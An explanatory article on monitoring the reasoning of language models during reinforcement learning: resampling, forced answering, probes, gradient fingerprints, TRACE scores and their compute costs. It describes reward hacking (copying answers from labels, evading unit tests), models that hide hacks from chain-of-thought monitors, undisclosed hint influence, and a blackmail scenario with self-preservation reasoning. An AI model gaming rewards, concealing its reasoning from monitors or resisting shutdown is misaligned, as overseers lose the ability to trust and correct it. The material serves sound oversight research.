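# Cheap proxies and causal tests for monitoring a model's reasoning during training

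## What is checked when a model's reasoning is monitored during training?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the chain of thought. A step is one unit of the chain of thought, usually a sentence or a paragraph. A rollout is one complete response, including both the reasoning and the answer. The model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different rollouts.

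People who oversee a model can inspect its chain of thought as well as its answer. A monitor is any procedure that scores rollouts for a property the overseer cares about, such as cheating on a test. It can be a second language model that reads the text, a small classifier attached to the first model's internals, or an experiment that alters the reasoning and records what happens to the answer. Monitoring can run during training, when many of the model's reasoning habits form.

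### One training update

In reinforcement learning, the model produces rollouts, a rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-reward rollouts more probable. The rule can be very simple when a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by comparing its mathematical answers with known solutions and running its code against test cases. The reward also covered the format of the response, but not the content of the reasoning.

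The update followed a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of rollouts, and GRPO compares every rollout with its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, a model might produce a group of four rollouts for the question "What is 17 × 24?" Rollouts A and B answer 408, which is correct, and earn a reward of 1. Rollouts C and D answer 398 and 418 and earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1 and C and D get −1. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers it for those in C and D. To limit the change, a clipping rule removes the gain from very large shifts in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.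 *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group contributes nothing to the update if all its rollouts earn the same reward, even if every answer is wrong.

In this basic form, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a calculation that produced the answer gets the same credit as an idle remark next to it. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model got the answer. Suppose the question was labeled "Problem 408", and rollout B copied the number from the label and wrote plausible arithmetic around it. B still has an advantage of +1, so the updated model will copy labels a little more often.

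This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted such a flaw in a set of mathematics problems by disguising the correct answer as a problem number. Their model learned to copy the number while its chain of thought still looked like ordinary working. Reward hacking also arises without a planted flaw. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe a training run at OpenAI in which a coding model found two ways to avoid the unit tests it was supposed to pass, and both spread to nearly every training environment.

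### Three questions about a rollout

An overseer may want to know whether a particular step changed the answer, whether the answer was settled before the reasoning ended, or whether the model exploited a flaw in the reward. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, three models might all respond to 17 × 24 with the same words: "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." A fourth model writes the same steps but answers −408, because a bug in its checker lets any negative number pass.

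| Where the answer came from | Would a different second step change it? | Was it settled before the first step? | Did the model exploit a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out in the text | Yes | No | No |
| Recalled from memory | No | Yes | No |
| Copied from the label "Problem 408" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worked out in the text, then given a minus sign | Yes | No | Yes |

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot distinguish the first three rows, because the words are identical. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that reading the reasoning can improve on reading the prompt alone only if the reasoning carries information about the output. Even then it may not help, because that information may have no bearing on the property the overseer is looking for.

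Resampling tests whether a step changed the answer. It cuts the chain of thought just before that step, lets the model continue many times, and compares the answers that follow a different step with those that follow the original step. Forced answering stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer at once, to test whether the answer was already settled.

The two tests can give different results for the same sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) follows a model as it works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading for the wrong answer, 20. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not, because the model had chosen the right method but not yet done the calculation.

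The point in the reasoning at which the answer becomes stable varies widely between models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found that the final answer usually became stable in one abrupt jump, on average near the middle. The jump often came after 13–23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. They kept only rollouts in which reasoning had improved the answer, so questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning do not explain the early jumps.

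Checking for reward hacking requires a test of the suspected flaw itself. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the correct number in the prompt with a wrong one and counted a response as a hack if the model then failed. This works when the overseer already knows the flaw. For unknown flaws, they proposed forcing the model to answer at several points in its reasoning. Their score, TRACE, measures how early the model can obtain the reward. They assumed that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. But a model can also answer early from memory, so they treated a score as a sign of hacking only if it exceeded the same model's average before training.

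### What a monitor can look at

Besides the text, a monitor can use numbers from inside the model.

Activations are the intermediate results of a language model's computation. The model is a stack of layers, and at each token every layer turns one long list of numbers into another. The model already computes these lists to produce its next token, so a monitor can record them with little overhead. A single number in a list seldom has an obvious meaning.

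Attention weights control how information moves between tokens. Each layer contains components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights sum to one. Averaging the weights between sentences shows roughly which earlier sentences a later one draws on. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads concentrate their weight on a few sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider an earlier result.

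A gradient measures how a chosen quantity would change if each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, changed slightly. Training uses gradients to update the parameters. A monitor can instead compute a gradient for a finished rollout, where the quantity is how improbable the text is under the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), Wang, Pham and colleagues compress each gradient into a short list of numbers and sort the lists into two clusters. A reviewer then looks at 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the reward hacks.

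A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, a researcher collects activations from rollouts with known labels, such as the option the model finally chose, and fits the classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens predicted a model's final answer hardly better than chance, while probes that pooled activations over many tokens did well.

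### Observing and intervening

A score computed from attention weights, gradients or a probe is observational, so it may correlate with the property of interest without helping to produce it. A causal intervention changes the prompt, the reasoning or the activations and measures how the outcome responds. A proxy check is a score that takes little compute to calculate and correlates with the property, but does not test it by intervening. Its fidelity is how closely it agrees with a causal test.

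In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, which flipped that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The signal therefore had some causal effect on the decision, but the probe's accuracy alone would not have shown how much.

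A readable signal sometimes isn't what it seems to be. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a classifier on a 7-billion-parameter model just before the model first mentioned a multiple-choice option that it would later reject. The classifier identified the option about to appear 79% of the time but the eventual answer only 30% of the time, which is close to chance, so it was detecting what the model would write next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing probe readings with causal interventions before treating them as evidence that a model has committed to an answer.

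Interventions can also mislead, because editing a step or blocking attention to it can put the model in a situation that would never occur in normal use. The model's response may then be weak evidence about the original rollout.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 rollouts a high, middle or low score, and a reliable test shows that 100 of them are reward hacks.

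| Monitor's score | Reward hacks | Clean rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 45 |
| Middle | 15 | 135 |
| Low | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Recall is the share of hacks the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean rollouts it flags. If only high scores count as flags, recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Counting middle scores too raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%.

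The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all such thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean rollout, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC in the table is 0.93.

None of these figures depends on how common hacks are, so they can be misleading when hacks are rare. Early in training, there might be 10 hacks in 1,000 rollouts. With the same 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, the monitor would catch 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

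### A model that changes at every update

Recall and AUROC measure a monitor's performance on rollouts from one version of a model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or more than five million rollouts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew much longer, so a monitor checked only on the starting model could not have been tested on the reasoning that appeared later.

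*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that one of its probes had a recall of 68% on the data used to build it, but only about 30% on the reward hacks that emerged during training. The model answered without a chain of thought, so the probe was monitoring its responses. Reward models, which are trained to score outputs, have a similar problem, and *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining them on fresh rollouts as the main model changes.

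If monitoring waits until training is over, a hack may already have spread everywhere. Baker and colleagues ran their monitor during training, which let them repair the faulty environments during the run. Hacks can also become harder to detect. The gradient method sorts rollouts into two clusters, and its accuracy fell once more than 90% of rollouts were hacks and few clean ones were left to form a cluster. Measuring repeatedly during training avoids some of these problems. The TRACE score rose sharply as a model began to hack and stayed flat in a model whose training had no flaw to exploit, while the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in both.

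### Alarms and rewards

A monitor that only raises alarms does not change the reward. People look at the flagged rollouts and may fix the environment or stop the run. When a monitor's output is part of the reward, it changes the update. If a monitor flags B, the one of the four rollouts that copied the label, and subtracts 1 from its reward, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. A's advantage rises from +1 to +1.73, and B's falls from +1 to −0.58, the same as for the two wrong answers. Subtracting from the reward in this way is a penalty, while the alternative, screening, drops B from the update.

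Penalizing a model based on a monitor's score rewards anything that lowers the score, including both honest work and hacks the monitor cannot detect. Baker and colleagues found that heavy training against a chain-of-thought monitor produced models that still hacked but no longer showed it in their reasoning. Using a monitor only to raise alarms may create a little of the same pressure, since fixing only the flaws it finds leaves the others in place, though Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this. Developers have also accidentally let the chain of thought affect the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training at OpenAI in which the language models that graded rollouts had access to the reasoning, and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

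A proxy check takes little enough compute to run on every rollout, but it measures something that only correlates with the property of interest, and training can weaken that correlation. Causal tests measure the property more directly, but testing a single response can take thousands of extra rollouts, so most training rollouts will never be tested this way.

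## How does resampling show what a reasoning step does?

When a model continues the same text several times, the continuations differ only because tokens are sampled at random. Comparing continuations that start with one reasoning step to those that start with another is therefore close to a randomized experiment on that step.

### Cutting, regenerating and comparing

Bogdan and colleagues worked with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences. Their procedure for a sentence S has four steps:

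1. Cut the chain of thought just before S and draw 100 continuations, each running to a final answer.
2. Cut just after S and draw another 100.
3. Discard any continuation from the first set whose opening sentence means the same as S. A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as the same if the cosine similarity of their lists is above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.
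4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p(a) be the share of continuations that end in answer a when S is kept, and q(a) the share when a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. The counterfactual importance of S is

importance(S) = sum over all answers a of q(a) × ln( q(a) / p(a) )

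It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

For example, a model might begin the problem 17 × 24 with the step "Split 24 into 20 and 4." Suppose the model's final answer is always either 408, which is correct, or 398, which is incorrect.

| Continuations | Number | End in 408 | End in 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original step kept | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| New step with the same meaning | 60 | 54 | 6 |
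| New step with a different meaning | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The procedure discards the 60 continuations in the middle row because they restate the original step and so can't show what happens without it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. With them included, the resampled answers would have split 74 to 26, and the importance would have been only 0.13.

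By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences that calculate or recall facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model with 8 billion parameters. Under forced answering, however, calculations ranked highest.

The same rollouts can also show how one step affects another. Bogdan and colleagues counted how often a later sentence appeared, in any wording, with and without an earlier one. In one response, the model was counting how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability that the model would review its steps by 32 percentage points, although its final answer was still wrong.

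### Content that comes back

Replacing a step once may have little effect if the model writes the same thing a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured a step's resilience, the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped reappearing. After each resampling, they searched the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match was close enough, they cut the text there and resampled again.

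A stricter version of counterfactual importance, called counterfactual++, uses only rollouts in which the removed sentence's content never returns. This filter depends on text written after the cut, so the rollouts that pass it may differ from the rest in more than the missing sentence.

The researchers applied both measures to a scenario adapted from earlier research on blackmail by AI systems. While managing a company's email, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model then sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

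Many of these chains contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was close to zero, at 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and a starting rate of 50%, that would be a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The ordinary measure had given every category similar scores, so this difference appeared only when the content was permanently excluded.

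Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part, since the model's internal processes may differ from its written reasoning. The experiment's design also limits the conclusion, because it removes a statement about survival from the reasoning but leaves the emails announcing the wipe in the prompt.

### Edits the model would not have written

A researcher can also change the reasoning by writing a new sentence into it. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To compare the two kinds, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or proposed an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many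 next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy edits barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The researchers also checked how often the text right after an insertion continued as if nothing had been added:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: mathematics |
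|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics, the order reversed, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. On-policy edits may therefore not have an advantage in every kind of task.

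Off-policy edits can still provide evidence when they change the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and leaves the question unchanged. If the answer then omits an item it would normally include, the hint must have influenced it. But if the answer stays the same, a similar thought might have affected it had the model produced that thought itself.

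### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also trace the influence of something the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

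They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning the model had written with the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

As Macar and colleagues pasted in more text, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused most of the increase. The written reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence, spread over many small choices. One such choice was whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, and argue that a monitor looking for one false statement may find none. However, they chose their 40 questions because the hint worked on them, and they note that hints usually don't change the answer.

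In a related experiment on hiring, an 8-billion-parameter model read eight résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities, and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. This gave an average effect for each cluster without intensive sampling of any one chain.

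The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already settled it. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. A statistical analysis without resampling attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male candidates to differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning. The reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender.

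### Importance as advantage

KL divergence has no sign. In the 17 × 24 example, the importance would still be 0.51 if the step had lowered the share of correct answers from 50% to 10%. It can also be large because probability moved between two answers that nobody cares about. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure from reinforcement learning instead:

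advantage of a step = probability of the outcome after the step − probability just before it

Here "advantage" refers to a single step, not to a whole rollout as in GRPO. The outcome can be a correct answer or, as in most of the paper's analyses, the same answer as the original response. In the example, the probability of 408 rises from 74% before the step to 90% after it, so the advantage is 0.16.

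The probability before the step includes continuations in which the model would have written the same step anyway. Du and colleagues prove a simple relation between the advantage and the effect of replacing the step with something else:

effect of replacing the step = advantage / (1 − probability of writing that step)

The model in the example writes the step, in some wording, 60% of the time. The effect of replacing it is therefore 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.40, which matches the drop from 90% to 50% in the table.

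Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 rollouts at every step, using small Qwen3 models and six sets of math problems. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, it suspected the problem setup, and the probability of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of a point and found a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

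A jump that large is easy to see, but most are smaller. In the worst case, comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 392 rollouts at each position. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighboring steps using a changepoint method, which divides the sequence of estimates into stretches where the probability is roughly constant. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, enough to estimate that probability accurately.

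A step counts as consequential if it lies exactly on a boundary between two stretches and the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points. The method found 17,310 boundaries, of which 7,563 met these conditions. Its main weakness is that it can mistake a gradual change for a jump at a single step. It did so 81% of the time in simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps. Up to 13% of the real sequences showed signs of such a gradual rise, most often when the model reasoned at length.

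Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in one test set. Many responses were likely to be correct before the reasoning began. With extended reasoning switched on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to be correct at every step, compared with 24% without it.

Hints made consequential steps even rarer. The model judged whether the author of an anecdote had behaved badly, with or without a line saying that an expert thought the author had not. Adding the line cut the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%, even though the model still wrote out reasons. A response can therefore mention a hint even though none of its steps, including the mention, changes the answer.

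### How much can a reader see in the text?

The two remarks in the geometry solution look alike, which suggests that reading is a poor way to find the important steps. Du and colleagues tested this with language models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all given only text. Some were judges, which rated each step from instructions alone, and the rest were critics, which were trained on rollout estimates from other problems.

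The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the reader ranks consequential steps above the rest. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential. Random guessing scores about 0.02 because consequential steps are so rare. Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and are therefore noisy. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling by measuring how well half of the rollouts could predict labels derived from the other half.

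| Readers of text, on problems like those used in training | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge reached one-ninth of the ceiling. Critics came close to the ceiling only on the steps they rated highest in wrong responses, where 55–60% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 61–62%. In correct responses, 8–16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

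Part of this gap may arise because incorrect responses often go wrong at the sentence that states the answer, and a critic can learn to flag that sentence. Larger critics were barely better than small ones, which suggests that the text holds limited information. The experiment used only fairly small critics and mathematics problems, so it does not establish a limit for the strongest current models.

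### Replacing a correct hint with a wrong one

A researcher can find reward hacks by changing the prompt instead of the reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used the input-swap test, which replaces a correct hint with a wrong one, to label the rollouts for evaluating TRACE. A response counts as clean if the model is right both times, and as a hack if it is right only with the correct hint.

The researchers consider replacing the hint with a wrong one a stricter test than removing it. A model that copies when it can might still solve the problem when there is nothing to copy, but a wrong hint will lead it to a wrong answer. This test needs a hint to swap, so flaws in the checker require a different test. For the checker that accepted any negative number, the researchers marked the same responses again with a checker that did not have that flaw.

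Wang, Pham and colleagues adopted the swap as the ground truth for their gradient method in mathematics and coding. Their third task was a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where a model could earn reward by guessing. These questions had no hint to replace, so the labels came from GPT-5 reading the reasoning and judging whether it was sound, not from an intervention.

Chance can produce false labels in the swap test. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a problem in 70% of attempts. If one new attempt decides the label, 30% of its honest successes will count as hacks. Several attempts under each hint would show that its success rate had not changed.

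A wrong hint can also mislead a model that had worked out its earlier answer itself. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a model on mathematics without hints and then measured how easily wrong hints swayed it. A model that fails when given a wrong hint is therefore susceptible to hints, but its earlier correct answer may not have come from one.

*CRoS* (2026) gives a model wrong hints to test whether its reasoning acknowledges them, and adds two useful controls. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so that errors the model would make anyway are not attributed to the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

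### Where the measurements can fail

Resampling can miss a necessary step if the model would almost always write it. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model reaches the correct answer from any point, so the step that works out one part of the expression has an advantage of zero, even though a different result there might have led to a wrong answer. Under their formula, if the model writes a step 99% of the time, the step's advantage is only a hundredth of the effect of replacing it. Counterfactual importance is meant to measure the full effect of replacing the step, but only about one continuation in 100 would show what happens without it.

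The answer can also be overdetermined, meaning that several parts of the reasoning are each enough to produce it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step, or replacing it with filler, revealed little about its importance because the model recovered the answer from the other steps. Its main experiments therefore remove many steps at once. A similar problem affects steps after the jump to a stable answer that Scalena and colleagues located. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences beyond the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

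The similarity cutoff is another weak point. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences in their data, so about half of the replacements count as different, however much their meaning changed. Macar and colleagues also used the median, but compared the sentences with another model, so the same pair could count as different in one study but not in the other. Numbers are a particular risk because "17 × 4 = 68" and "17 × 4 = 58" are nearly the same sentence but lead to different answers.

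Sampling noise biases estimates of KL divergence upward, because the measure cannot be negative. If a step has no effect and two answers are equally likely, 100 rollouts on each side will give an average importance of about 0.01. If only eight resampled continuations pass the similarity filter, the average rises to about 0.07. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such continuations. This affects calculations more than plans, because the model tends to write the same calculation again, which leaves fewer continuations that pass the filter.

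Resampling measures a step's total effect. The model regenerates everything after the cut, so the result includes the step's influence on later steps. A plan can have a large total effect even if the model never refers back to it when writing the answer. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to individual sentences, which is a less natural intervention.

### Causes, descriptions and ground truth

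A step can change the answer without describing how the model reached it. In the hiring experiment, sentences about seniority and skills affected the decision, and the model wrote them at different rates for different candidates, but its reasoning didn't explain why the rates differed. A sentence can also prompt what follows. "Wait" makes the model more likely to look for an error, but doesn't describe how it will find one.

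Jia and colleagues distinguish necessary reasoning from complete reasoning. Reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. The transplanted reasoning was necessary but not complete, because it passed on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

A model that discloses a hint more often can score lower on a measure of how much its answers depend on its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the other model's when access to the reasoning was blocked. Jia and colleagues treat this as a bias in their KL measure of necessity. It may also mean that models that disclose more don't always depend more on what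 they write.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) aims to test the computation underlying a reasoning step instead of the step's wording. It makes targeted changes to the model's parameters and measures how the model's confidence in the answer changes. This method relies on an idealized account of how the model anticipates its next steps.

A monitor's "ground truth" is therefore the result of a specified intervention on a specified version of the model. For a step, it is how much the model's answers change when it continues differently, measured with a specified cutoff and number of rollouts. For a hack, it is whether the reward depended on the hint. A proxy that predicted counterfactual importance perfectly would still differ from advantage for a step the model nearly always writes.

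The label also has to be repeatable. Du and colleagues split their rollouts in half and checked whether the steps selected with one half held up in the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps chosen by the changepoint method held up, compared with 10–36% of those chosen by testing each step separately. Even a perfect proxy would appear wrong most of the time if it were measured against the separate tests.

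## What does each check cost, and how far can resampling be cut down?

A full resampling test generates thousands of times as much text as the response it examines. The averages that Bogdan and colleagues report are enough to estimate the cost. Their responses had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and they drew 100 continuations per sentence. A continuation from the first sentence is about as long as the whole response, while one from the last sentence is very short. If continuations average half the response, or 2,104 tokens, the total is

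144 sentences × 100 continuations × 2,104 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

The continuations total 7,200 times the length of the response. Each set is used twice, as the continuations drawn just after one sentence and just before the next, which halves the total. A convenient unit for these counts is the trace-length, the number of tokens in an average response.

If a training update uses 256 rollouts, generating them takes 256 trace-lengths, and fully testing just one of them takes about 28 times that.

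Models that reason at length take at least as much compute to test. Du and colleagues found a median of about 300 steps per response when a small model worked on competition problems with extended reasoning on. Even with 50 continuations per step instead of 100, testing one response of that length means generating about 7,500 trace-lengths of text. To save compute, they left out responses with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, so their results don't cover the longest reasoning.

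### Fewer steps and fewer continuations

An overseer could instead test five steps of one response, generating 20 continuations from the point before each step and 20 from the point after it. Those 200 continuations would take about as many tokens as 100 full traces, or 39% of the tokens generated for the batch. Running the test only at every tenth update would lower the average to 4% per update.

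Generation takes up most of an update, so these percentages translate fairly directly into time. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics. Their timings for a 3-billion-parameter model imply that generation took about 86% of an ordinary update. At that ratio, 39% more generation would make the update about a third longer.

The smaller test is also less precise. If N continuations on each side of a step end in a given answer with probability p, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

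standard error = √( 2 × p × (1 − p) / N )

This is largest at p = 0.5, the value used in the table. The third column shows the difference that a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

| Continuations on each side | Standard error | Smallest reliably detectable difference | Cost per step, in trace-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 8 |
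| 20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 100 |

Eight continuations can reliably detect only a step that nearly decides the answer, such as one that raises its probability from 15% to 85%. Twenty would usually detect the step in the geometry solution that found the sign error and raised the probability from 52% to 94%. But the median jump among the steps that Du and colleagues classed as consequential was 31 percentage points, and 20 continuations would detect a jump of that size only about half the time.

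Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many continuations. Du and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10-point difference takes 392 continuations per side, so testing a single step at that precision takes about one and a half times as much compute as generating the batch. Precision improves when the answer is very likely or very unlikely. At p = 0.1, 50 continuations can detect a difference of about 17 points instead of 28.

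Counterfactual importance needs more continuations than the table shows, because it discards those that restate the original step. If half are discarded, ten of 20 continuations remain, which is about the minimum for a reliable estimate, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.19.

The overseer also has to choose which five steps to test. If 1.8% of steps are consequential, as in one of Du and colleagues' test sets, five steps picked at random will include a consequential one only about 9% of the time. Macar and colleagues expect that choosing positions strategically could let resampling use much less compute, but for now they consider resampling better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

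One option is to skip the steps after the answer has become stable. If that happens halfway through, this removes half the steps but only a quarter of the generated text, because continuations from late steps are short. The full test would still require generating 5,400 trace-lengths.

Pooling data from neighboring steps makes jump detection more accurate without requiring more continuations. In simulations with 50 continuations per step, Du and colleagues' changepoint method located a 20-point jump 73–77% of the time, compared with 38–42% for testing each step separately. It also raised false alarms in fewer than 0.04% of sequences without a jump, compared with 14–25% for the separate tests. But the method needs measurements at many consecutive steps, so it can't make up for sparse data at five scattered steps.

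A model that takes less compute to run could also write the continuations. Du and colleagues note that an earlier method for scoring reasoning steps did this with only eight continuations per step. Its results are useful as a rough training signal, but they describe the original model only if both models are equally likely to succeed from the same point.

### Forcing an answer at every step

Forced answering avoids generating most of the tokens that resampling needs because the model writes only an answer at each cut. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) force an answer of at most 64 tokens at every step boundary. For a response with 144 steps, that is at most 9,216 tokens, or 2.2 trace-lengths. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 forced answers per sentence, which at 64 tokens each would take up to 219 trace-lengths, or 3% of the tokens in the full resampling test.

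Parekh and Goyal call the first cut at which the model gives the correct answer the commitment point. If a response has T steps and commits at step c, they measure the share of reasoning that comes after commitment as

(T − c) / (T − 1)

A 20-step response that commits at step 8 scores 12/19, or 0.63. The method generates one answer per cut, choosing the most probable token each time. This saves compute, but a lucky guess can place the commitment point too early. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random would be right at the first cut about a quarter of the time, and every later step would then count as unnecessary. The definition also counts only commitment to the correct answer, so a response that settles early on a wrong one scores zero, as if it had never committed.

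However cheap it is, forced answering still misses plans such as the decision to convert 66666 to decimal.

### Scoring truncated reasoning with TRACE

TRACE, a reward-hacking score from Wang, Joshi and colleagues, is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. To compute it, they cut the reasoning at fixed percentages of its length, forced answers at each cut, and averaged the rewards of those answers. For math problems, they sampled five answers per cut. For coding problems, they generated one program per cut and used the share of test cases it passed as the reward.

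Suppose that two responses to 17 × 24 both end in 408, but one copies the answer from the problem's label:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, copied answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Average reward, worked answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

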